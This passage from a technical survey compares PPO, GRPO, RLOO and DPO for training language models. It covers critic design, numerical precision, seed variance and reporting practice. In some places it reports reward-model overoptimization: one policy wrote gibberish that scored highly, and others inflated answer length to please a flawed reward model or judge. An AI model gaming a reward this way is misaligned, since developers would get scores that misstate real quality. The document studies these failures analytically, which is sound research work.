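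They also stopped normalising advantages. When the policy gets nearly everything right, advantages and updates should shrink. But normalisation divides advantages by their standard deviation, and if that is 0.01, the remaining noise becomes 100 times as large. Normalisation helped a great deal in the programming experiments described earlier, but most of those programs were wrong. It may therefore be useful early in training and harmful once the policy has nearly solved its training set.

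### Unfinished responses

A response that reaches the length limit often gets a misleading reward, so some teams leave unfinished responses out of training. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make training worse if the critic isn't trained on those responses either.

Let $C$ mean that a response finishes. A critic trained only on finished responses learns to predict $V = \mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$, their average reward. If the policy also trains only on finished responses, its average update is

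$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - V)\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x) \mid C\big] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$$

PPO then increases the average reward among finished responses rather than among all responses. Each finished response is compared only with other finished ones, so training doesn't encourage the policy to finish more often.

Suppose one policy finishes 80% of its responses with an average reward of 0.5, another finishes 20% with an average of 0.6, and unfinished responses get 0. Over all responses, the first policy averages 0.40 and the second averages 0.12, but the filtered objective is higher for the second.

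To fix this, Zhou and colleagues leave unfinished responses out of the policy's training but keep them in the critic's. For the first policy in the example, the critic's prediction then falls from 0.5 to 0.4. An average finished response gets an advantage of 0.1, which encourages the policy to finish.

They tested this with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on open-ended programming problems that give partial credit. With unfinished responses filtered out of both the policy's and the critic's data, the reward of finished responses improved, but the share of unfinished ones approached 100%. With no filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Filtering only the policy's data worked best, but the reward still dropped sharply around step 160.

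### Prompts with noisy rewards

Zhou and colleagues trace the remaining instability to prompts whose responses get widely varying rewards. For a given prompt, the average squared gradient at the critic's last layer is proportional to

$$(V - \mathbb{E}[R])^2 + \text{Var}(R)$$

The first term is the critic's error, and the second is noise that remains even when the critic is exactly right. Suppose the critic is wrong by 0.1 on two prompts whose rewards have standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.5. The sums are 0.0125 and 0.26. The noisy prompt therefore contributes 21 times as much, although the critic's error is the same on both, and the imbalance grows as the critic improves.

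EasyPPO divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its rewards, and sets a minimum for that standard deviation so that prompts with identical rewards don't get enormous weights. In the example, the sums become 5 and 1.04, and the critic learns more from the consistent prompt.

The remaining change is to split the critic's batch into four smaller ones. If one response produces an extreme gradient, gradient clipping shrinks the update for everything in the same batch. With four batches, this clipping doesn't shrink the updates from the other three. Splitting further gives noisier gradients, so four is a compromise.

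The table shows each method's best validation score. All the methods had a 30-step critic warm-up.

| Method | Coding | Mathematics | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO, filtering only the policy's data | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| HL-Gauss critic | 10.43 | 63.13 | 42.33 |
| VAPO, without its extra loss | 5.58 | 54.90 | 40.36 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

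The relative gains over PPO are 14.89% on coding, 2.28% on mathematics and 9.47% on search. Each figure comes from a single plotted run per method. The mathematics test has only 30 problems, so the gain there, 1.46 points, is less than half a problem. The evidence for stability is better, because Zhou and colleagues ran the coding experiment three times for two of the methods. None of the three EasyPPO runs collapsed, but two of the three runs that only filtered the policy's data did. HL-Gauss and VAPO both scored below ordinary PPO on coding and mathematics, so their earlier gains may depend on the setup. The comparison doesn't include a method without a critic.

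### What carries over to learned reward models

VC-PPO (the method with a warm-up and decoupled GAE), VAPO and EasyPPO were all developed on RLVR, where a program scores the responses. Rewards fade as responses get longer, so long chat answers should have the same problem. The bias from initialising the critic from a reward model should also appear in RLHF, since the practice comes from there.

The argument about unfinished responses applies to any reward, but EasyPPO's remedy works only if finished responses score higher on average than unfinished ones. If unfinished responses get a fixed score that is too high, as described earlier for summaries, keeping them in the critic's training data raises the critic's predictions above the scores of finished responses, and the policy learns not to finish.

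Weighting prompts by their noise is more promising for RLHF, because reward models give continuous scores and EasyPPO gained most on the task with continuous rewards. But it requires several responses to each prompt (EasyPPO used 16 or 32), so a team would have to train a critic and also generate a group of responses per prompt. Restricting the critic's range is easy only if the rewards have known limits, for example because the team clips them or uses a win probability as the reward.

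### Using other responses as the baseline

Once a team samples several responses to each prompt, it can use their average reward in place of the critic. With $k$ responses, RLOO's baseline for each one is the average reward of the other $k-1$. Leaving out the response's own reward keeps the baseline independent of the response, so the baseline doesn't bias the gradient. It does add noise, because a few responses give only a rough average. If rewards for a prompt have variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage has variance

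$$\sigma^2\Big(1 + \frac{1}{k-1}\Big)$$

This variance is $2\sigma^2$ with two responses, $1.33\sigma^2$ with four and $1.07\sigma^2$ with 16. A perfect prediction of the prompt's average reward would give $\sigma^2$, so four responses already provide most of the benefit.

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can exaggerate tiny differences. The best response gets an advantage of 1.41 whether the scores are 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99 or 3, 1, 1 and −1. With RLOO, it gets 0.013 in the first case and 2.67 in the second. A learned reward model is often unreliable when two scores are nearly equal, so RLOO's advantages are safer for such prompts. Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO, leaves out the division for a similar reason.

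Both methods save the critic's memory and computation, along with the work of warming it up and tuning it. But they need several responses per prompt, so a batch of 512 responses covers only 32 prompts if each gets 16. A good opening is also penalised when a later mistake lowers the response's reward. These errors in assigning credit average out over many responses, but that takes more data.

### Results with learned reward models

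Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) make the strongest case against the critic in RLHF in *Back to Basics*. The policy has already been trained extensively, so it puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, which they argue keeps gradient noise low. Because the reward model scores only whole responses, they treat each response as a single action instead of valuing its parts. In their PPO runs on Anthropic's chat data, the reward was highest with $\lambda = 1$ and fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased, which suggests that relying on the critic's predictions did more harm than good.

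The comparison used Reddit summaries and Anthropic's chat data, with models of about 7 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4 preferred to reference answers.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Chat, Pythia | Chat, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| Moving average of past rewards as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
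| Learned baseline, $\lambda = 1$, no clipping | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

PPO's low score on the Llama chat task may reflect a failed run. Its responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four responses, and Yuan and colleagues saw very short output when the critic was biased. The learned baseline with $\lambda = 1$ did much better than PPO on that task, so having a learned baseline was not the main problem. It still did slightly worse than a moving average, which takes almost no computation, and that comparison is better evidence against the critic than PPO's low score. RLOO did better still, but it required sampling more responses per prompt.

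Hou and colleagues found almost no difference in benchmark scores between PPO and GRPO. The average scores on five benchmarks differed by at most 0.3 points, with either size of reward model and either number of responses per prompt. But PPO's reward rose more steadily during training, while GRPO moved further from the supervised model and its responses grew much longer. Hou and colleagues had to shrink GRPO's negative rewards to keep it stable. GRPO usually preserved general knowledge better.

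Their PPO also normalised rewards across the responses to each prompt, so it had a group baseline as well as a critic. The result therefore shows that a critic added little to final scores when the group average was already available. It is weaker evidence about PPO with one response per prompt.

Leaving out the critic does not protect a policy from a flawed reward model. In Çağatan and colleagues' experiment, the policy that learned to write longer answers was trained with RLOO advantages, which are computed without a critic.

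### When a critic repays its cost

Some newer results from RLVR favour keeping the critic. Qi and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 30 billion parameters on maths. With one response per prompt, their critic matched or beat a group baseline that used 16 responses per prompt and the same total number of responses. Their recipe also improved training with rewards based on written grading criteria, which are closer to human preferences than a maths checker is.

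Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, explain why such comparisons disagree. They ran more than 1,200 experiments, 96 of them with language models, and gave PPO and GRPO the same policy objective so that only the advantages differed. For a batch of $B$ responses, they estimate how closely the update points in the ideal direction as

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement. $c$ measures how closely the method's average update matches the right direction, and $\nu$ measures the update's noise. A critic usually lowers $\nu$, but its errors can lower $c$. A larger batch reduces the effect of noise but can't correct the average direction.

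Suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 200$, while GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 256 responses, PPO's update scores 0.60 and GRPO's scores 0.45. With 4,096 responses, PPO's scores 0.78 and GRPO's scores 0.90. Their scores are equal at about 1,220 responses.

The experiments followed this pattern. On maths problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO overtook PPO at batches of about 1,000 responses when PPO relied heavily on its critic's predictions. When PPO relied on them lightly, the two methods performed equally well from 256 responses upwards. On long computer tasks with a 4-billion-parameter model, PPO was still ahead at 512 responses, and GRPO drew level only at 2,048. The critic was worth the extra computation at small batches, but once GRPO caught up, GRPO needed less computation for the same performance. The computer tasks had one training run per setting, and the maths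 critic was given the correct answer and a solution, which would not exist for most chat prompts.

These results make the older RLHF findings less surprising. The preference-based runs compared earlier used small batches of 32 to 512 responses, which favours a critic. But summaries and chat answers are shorter than computer tasks, and this shorter length favours a group average. Wei and colleagues did not test reward models trained on human preferences, so the batch size at which the two methods perform equally well in RLHF is unknown.

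A team that keeps the critic can check whether it is useful by measuring its explained variance:

$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}(R - V)}{\text{Var}(R)}$$

A perfect critic has an explained variance of 1, and one that always predicts the same value has an explained variance of 0. A critic that scores below 0 adds more noise than it removes. *EVPO* (2026) found that the sign of the explained variance reliably predicts whether the critic helps or hurts. The formula has to use the final rewards, because Qi and colleagues found that explained variance can approach 1 during unstable training if the target includes the critic's own predictions.

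Explained variance can also be positive just because the critic predicts which prompts tend to get high scores. Averaging the scores of several responses to each prompt would give the same information without training a critic. Calculating explained variance separately for each prompt, using predictions from partway through the responses, shows whether the critic can also tell better responses to the same prompt from worse ones.

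## Why do different teams get different results from PPO?

Published comparisons disagree about whether PPO is worth using. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* found that well-tuned PPO beats DPO, and Ivison and colleagues also found PPO somewhat better. Other teams spent weeks of GPU time on PPO and got worse results than with simpler methods.

### Three disappointing results

In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-7B on scores from a larger language model. They tried 16 PPO settings, combining four learning rates with four penalties for unfinished responses. None produced a policy that did well on all three datasets, so they left PPO out of their next experiment. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred each policy's responses to the supervised model's.

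| Method | Reddit summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed set of human-labelled pairs | 67.2% | 81.3% | 77.9% |
| DPO on new pairs from the policy | 78.5% | 89.8% | 83.6% |
| RLOO | 80.2% | 88.3% | 84.6% |
| PPO | 65.9% | 72.9% | 82.2% |

PPO still beat the supervised model everywhere and did better than fixed-pair DPO on harmlessness. RLOO used the same scores, so they weren't the problem. The critic is a likelier cause. It was an extra output on the policy's network, so training it also changed the policy, and He and colleagues suggest trying a separate one. They also kept the KL coefficient at 0.05 throughout their search and used only the helpfulness data to choose settings for all three datasets. A biased critic or the penalty for unfinished responses could explain why PPO's helpful answers averaged 185 characters, compared with 379 for RLOO.

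Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, used PPO to train Llama 2 7B with each of two reward models. On WebGPT prompts, the policy trained with the better reward model won 69.8% of AlpacaEval comparisons, and the one trained with the weaker reward model won 65.2%. The supervised model won 60.2%, and ordinary DPO on the human-labelled pairs won 65.6%. Khaki, Li and colleagues conclude that PPO is more sensitive to the reward model than their own method, which uses a reward model to pick DPO pairs from the supervised model's responses. The evidence for this is weak, because each win rate has a standard error of about 2.7 points and the gap between the two PPO policies could easily be chance. At one setting, their own method did more than 5 points worse with the better reward model than with the weaker one.

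*Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training* (Xu, Rosset and colleagues, 2023) reports the worst failure. The researchers made preference pairs without a judge by assuming a stronger model's answer always beats a weaker one's. PPO with a reward model trained on these pairs produced gibberish and won none of its comparisons. When asked to make a fried-rice recipe vegan, the policy wrote broken words that scored 34.6, while the supervised model's coherent answer scored 22.2. The researchers suspect that the reward model had learned superficial differences in wording between GPT-4 and InstructGPT.

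With public reward models, the output became coherent, but the policy won only 36% of comparisons with the supervised model it started from. With the automatically made pairs, DPO won 70%. But DPO trained directly on GPT-4's answers, while PPO trained only on the policy's own. Ordinary supervised training on GPT-4's answers won 65%, so most of DPO's gain may have come from imitating a stronger model.

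### Tuning, reward models and tasks

In the programming experiments described earlier, three tuning changes raised PPO from well below the supervised model to clearly above it, but they hardly affected the chat score. Poor tuning is therefore a better explanation for failures on code than for failures on chat, although none of the three studies with disappointing results varied the learning rate and KL coefficient together.

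Reward-model quality probably explains the gibberish, but not the results of He and colleagues, because their RLOO policy learned well from the same scores. The task also matters, partly because unit tests are harder to exploit than a learned reward model.

Comparisons also depend on which version of DPO a team uses. In He and colleagues' experiment, replacing fixed response pairs with new ones improved DPO by 6 to 11 points, which is at least as large as most of the differences between PPO and fixed-pair DPO. The labels also changed from human to AI judgements, so the new responses may explain only part of the gain.

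Software bugs can also make PPO look worse than it is. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* found that some combinations of libraries silently froze the policy's adapters, so training ran and calculated losses but the policy never changed. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Implementation Matters in Deep RL* that small code details, such as reward scaling, accounted for most of PPO's advantage over TRPO on simulated control tasks.

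### Random seeds

A random seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices, such as the order of the prompts and the tokens the policy samples. Seeds strongly affect results in reinforcement learning because the policy produces its own training data. If the policy samples one different token, the batch changes, and so do the next update and later responses.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson and colleagues (2018) ran TRPO ten times with the same settings on a simulated robot. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms.

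Huang and colleagues trained summarization policies of three sizes with four seeds each. Two of the four runs with the smallest policy (1 billion parameters) ended in the severe overoptimization described earlier. If the true failure rate is 50%, three teams that each run this setup once have a 75% chance of disagreeing about whether it works. Four runs are too few to estimate that rate precisely, since two failures in four are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

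Each seed also produced a new supervised model and a new reward model. The reward models' accuracy hardly varied across seeds, but the spread of their scores varied more. At 2.8 billion parameters, the standard deviation of that spread across seeds was 15% of its average. A fixed KL coefficient was therefore stronger relative to the reward for some seeds than for others. The smallest reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% and 77% for the larger sizes, which may be why the smallest policies failed.

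Other recent experiments show less variation. *MLToolBench* (2026) trains a 35-billion-parameter agent to do machine learning tasks, *WinDOM* (2026) trains a small model to find items on a screen, and *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) has AI agents improve a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Seeds | Variation in results |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, 1B summarizer (Huang and colleagues) | 4 | Two runs won less than 20% of comparisons |
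| PPO, 7B summarizer (He and colleagues) | 3 | 65.9 ± 5.2% |
| RLOO, 7B summarizer (He and colleagues) | 3 | 80.2 ± 0.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, 35B agent (*MLToolBench*) | 3 | 47.9 ± 1.0% |
| GRPO, screen tasks (*WinDOM*) | 3 | Highest and lowest differ by 0.4 to 0.9 points |
| Training run by AI agents (*ParetoRSI-Gym*) | 3 | Standard deviation mostly 1 to 3 points, at most 6.9 |

The *MLToolBench* and *WinDOM* runs all start from one shared checkpoint, so differences between supervised models don't contribute to the variation in their results. A program can check the answers to their tasks, so differences between learned reward models don't contribute either.

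The usual error bar on a benchmark score covers only the choice of test questions, not the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran the same training with different seeds and found that this variation was about twice as large as the error bar.

Fixing the seed doesn't make a run repeatable either. *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026) used PPO to choose investments, and repeated runs with one seed on the same device covered 72% of the range of validation results across 100 seeds. The runs differ because a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the sum depend on the order. In the 16-bit bfloat16 format, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding the two ones first gives 258. Software can enforce a fixed order, which slows training somewhat and makes runs with the same seed identical, but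 it doesn't reduce the differences between seeds.

PPO may also be unusually sensitive to brief disturbances. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* that, on a simulated robot, one spike in the learning rate made PPO collapse permanently, while two other algorithms remained stable.

### When two programs disagree about a probability

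Most teams generate responses with one program, such as vLLM, and train the policy with another. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two programs use different GPU code, add numbers in different orders and may round differently. The programs can therefore assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. PPO then trains on responses from a policy slightly different from the one it is updating.

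The two programs' probabilities differ little on average, but they can differ greatly on individual tokens. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found gaps of up to 1.0, where one program gave a token a probability near 1 and the other gave it one near 0.

Rounding contributes to these gaps. The bfloat16 format (BF16) stores 7 bits of a number's fractional part, while the other common 16-bit format, FP16, stores 10, so BF16's rounding steps are eight times as large. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, *Relax* (2026) measured an average log-probability gap of 0.0122 per token in BF16 and 0.0016 in FP16.

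A gap of 0.0122 changes a token's probability ratio by a factor of $e^{0.0122}$, or 1.2%. The log-probability of a whole response is the sum over its tokens, so the errors add up too. If each error has the average size and a random sign, the total after $T$ tokens is typically $0.0122\sqrt{T}$. If every error has the same sign, it is $0.0122\,T$. The table shows the resulting factor between the two programs' probabilities for the whole response.

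| Response length | BF16, random signs | FP16, random signs | BF16, all the same sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 1.09 | 1.01 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 tokens | 1.47 | 1.05 | about 200,000 |
| 10,000 tokens | 3.39 | 1.17 | about $10^{53}$ |

Real errors probably fall between these extremes. Standard PPO calculates a separate ratio for each token, so an average error of 1.2% is well within its clipping range. The risk is in the few tokens with very large gaps. Rounding is therefore unlikely to explain much of the conflict between results on summaries and short chat answers, but it matters more for long reasoning and for methods that weight whole responses.

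### Fixes for numerical errors

One remedy is to weight each token's update by the ratio of its two probabilities, as described earlier for quantised generation. *QaRL* (2026) applies this weight alongside PPO's own probability ratio. The weight corrects for the choice of each token but not for the text before it, which also came from the generation program. Correcting for that text would require multiplying the weights together, and the table shows how unstable their product can be.

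Changing the number format addresses the problem more directly. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identifies BF16 rounding as the root cause and reports that FP16 made training more stable across several algorithms and models. In *Relax*, learning was also faster at first with FP16, but the final rewards differed by less than 0.03. However, FP16 can't represent numbers above 65,504, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends BF16 for reinforcement learning because the rescaling that FP16 needs often fails when gradients are erratic.

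A later experiment suggests that BF16 doesn't cause collapse by itself. In *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026), turning off a compiler optimization in vLLM prevented the collapse while keeping BF16. BF16 still learned more slowly because rounding erased more of the small changes to the weights. For example, BF16 numbers just above 0.001 are about 0.0000076 apart, so an update of 0.000001 is rounded away, while FP16 numbers are about 0.00000095 apart there, so the same update changes the weight. After one round of training, 9.2% of the weights had changed in FP16 and 1.2% in BF16.

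Stochastic rounding closes this gap by sometimes rounding a small update up to a full step. In the example, BF16 would round up about 13% of the time, which preserves the update on average. BF16 with stochastic rounding matched FP16's progress on models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. A higher learning rate also closed the gap but made the policy drift further.

*Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* switched PPO from BF16 to 32-bit numbers because models with fewer than 200 million parameters had produced probability ratios above a million in the first few updates. Rounding the log-probabilities can't be the only cause, because a ratio of a million requires a difference of 13.8 between two log-probabilities, and BF16 values between 8 and 16 are only 0.06 apart. Errors earlier in the calculation or a bug may have contributed. The paper added other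 safeguards at the same time, so it doesn't show how much 32-bit arithmetic helped by itself.

More precision may also expose a learning rate that is too high. In a small test with a robot policy, *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that training still collapsed with 32-bit numbers, and argued that rounding had been hiding this problem. Most of the language-model measurements come from GRPO with checkable answers, so the size of these effects in PPO with a learned reward model is uncertain.

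### Unequal searches and missing runs

A method can look better only because its developers tried more settings. Suppose results vary between settings with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the best of 16 settings scores 5.3 points above a typical one, and the best of three scores 2.5 points above. A new method tuned over 16 settings would therefore beat an equally good baseline with default settings by about 5 points.

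Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) criticize this practice in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*. They compared DPO with two variants over many settings. With the best settings for each, DPO won 47.5% of comparisons with a variant called SimPO. At the 75th percentile of settings, it won 44.3%. A team that can try only a few settings would therefore see a larger difference than the best results suggest. They also searched unevenly, trying 24 combinations of SimPO's special settings but only five values of DPO's. They didn't test PPO, which has more settings to search.

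Leaving out failed runs has a similar effect. If Huang and colleagues had dropped their two failed runs, the 1-billion-parameter policy would have looked reliable. They published the supervised, reward and PPO models for all 12 combinations of size and seed, along with the training logs. Licensing restrictions prevented Xu and colleagues from releasing their data or trained models, so nobody else can check whether their reward model would also have failed with different PPO code.

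### Judges and checkpoints

Automatic judges may reward length. On Reddit summaries, He and colleagues also tested repeated supervised training on the best of four responses. This method's summaries averaged 409 characters and won 98% of comparisons, while RLOO's averaged 162 characters and won 80%. He and colleagues regard the long summaries as a sign of overoptimization. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, longer PPO summaries also won more often, but PPO beat the supervised model at every length. A judge's preference for length can therefore make a real improvement look larger than it is, as well as make a model seem improved when it isn't.

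A judge may also favour text like its own. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may slightly prefer models trained on GPT-4's answers, which would help DPO in their comparison. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* calculates its win rates with the same reward model that PPO optimized, so those win rates can't reveal overoptimization.

Choosing the best checkpoint after seeing the test results inflates the score further. He and colleagues saved 15 to 20 checkpoints per run, tested them on 1,000 prompts, and reported the best one. At a true win rate of 70%, each measurement has a standard error of 1.4 points. If 20 checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the best would appear about 2.7 points better than it was. The real effect is probably smaller because the checkpoints share the same prompts.

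Checkpoint selection is fair if it uses separate data. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, choosing checkpoints by a separate score raised one agent's results by 1.4 to 3.2 points across five subjects. *MLToolBench* avoids choosing among checkpoints by testing only the final one from each run.

### The minimum worth reporting

| What to publish | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Preference pairs, prompts, and the supervised and reward models | 28 GB of storage for two 7B models, if licences allow it |
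| Code, software versions, all settings, number formats and the spread of reward scores | Almost nothing |
| Every setting tried for each method, and every failed run | Almost nothing if the team keeps its logs |
| Separate results for at least three seeds, and which models each seed changed | Two more training runs |
| The rule for choosing checkpoints, set before testing on separate prompts | One more set of evaluations |
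| The judge's version and instructions, all test responses and their lengths | Almost nothing |
| Human judgements of 500 pairs of responses | $50 to $350 at the Skywork team's prices |

The extra training runs are usually the main expense. Xu and colleagues' PPO run took 24 hours on 16 GPUs, or 384 GPU-hours. Two more seeds would take 768 GPU-hours, about $1,500 at an assumed price of $2 per hour. The cost is trivial for very small models, since *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* used about 16 GPU-hours for all 15 of its combinations of model and dataset. Ahrabian and colleagues' broad search used about 86,000 GPU-hours, or $172,000 at the same price.

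Three seeds are enough to reveal a large problem but not always enough to compare two methods. With $n$ seeds per method and a standard deviation of $s$ between seeds, the difference between two averages has a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With three seeds per method, the standard error of the difference between two methods' mean scores is 0.8 points when the standard deviation across seeds, $s$, is 1.0, as in *MLToolBench*, and 4.2 points when $s$ is 5.2, as in the PPO summaries from He and colleagues. Reducing the 4.2 points to 1 would take 54 runs per method. Few teams can do that many, so when the first three seeds differ this much, it makes more sense to look for the cause of the instability than to rank the methods.
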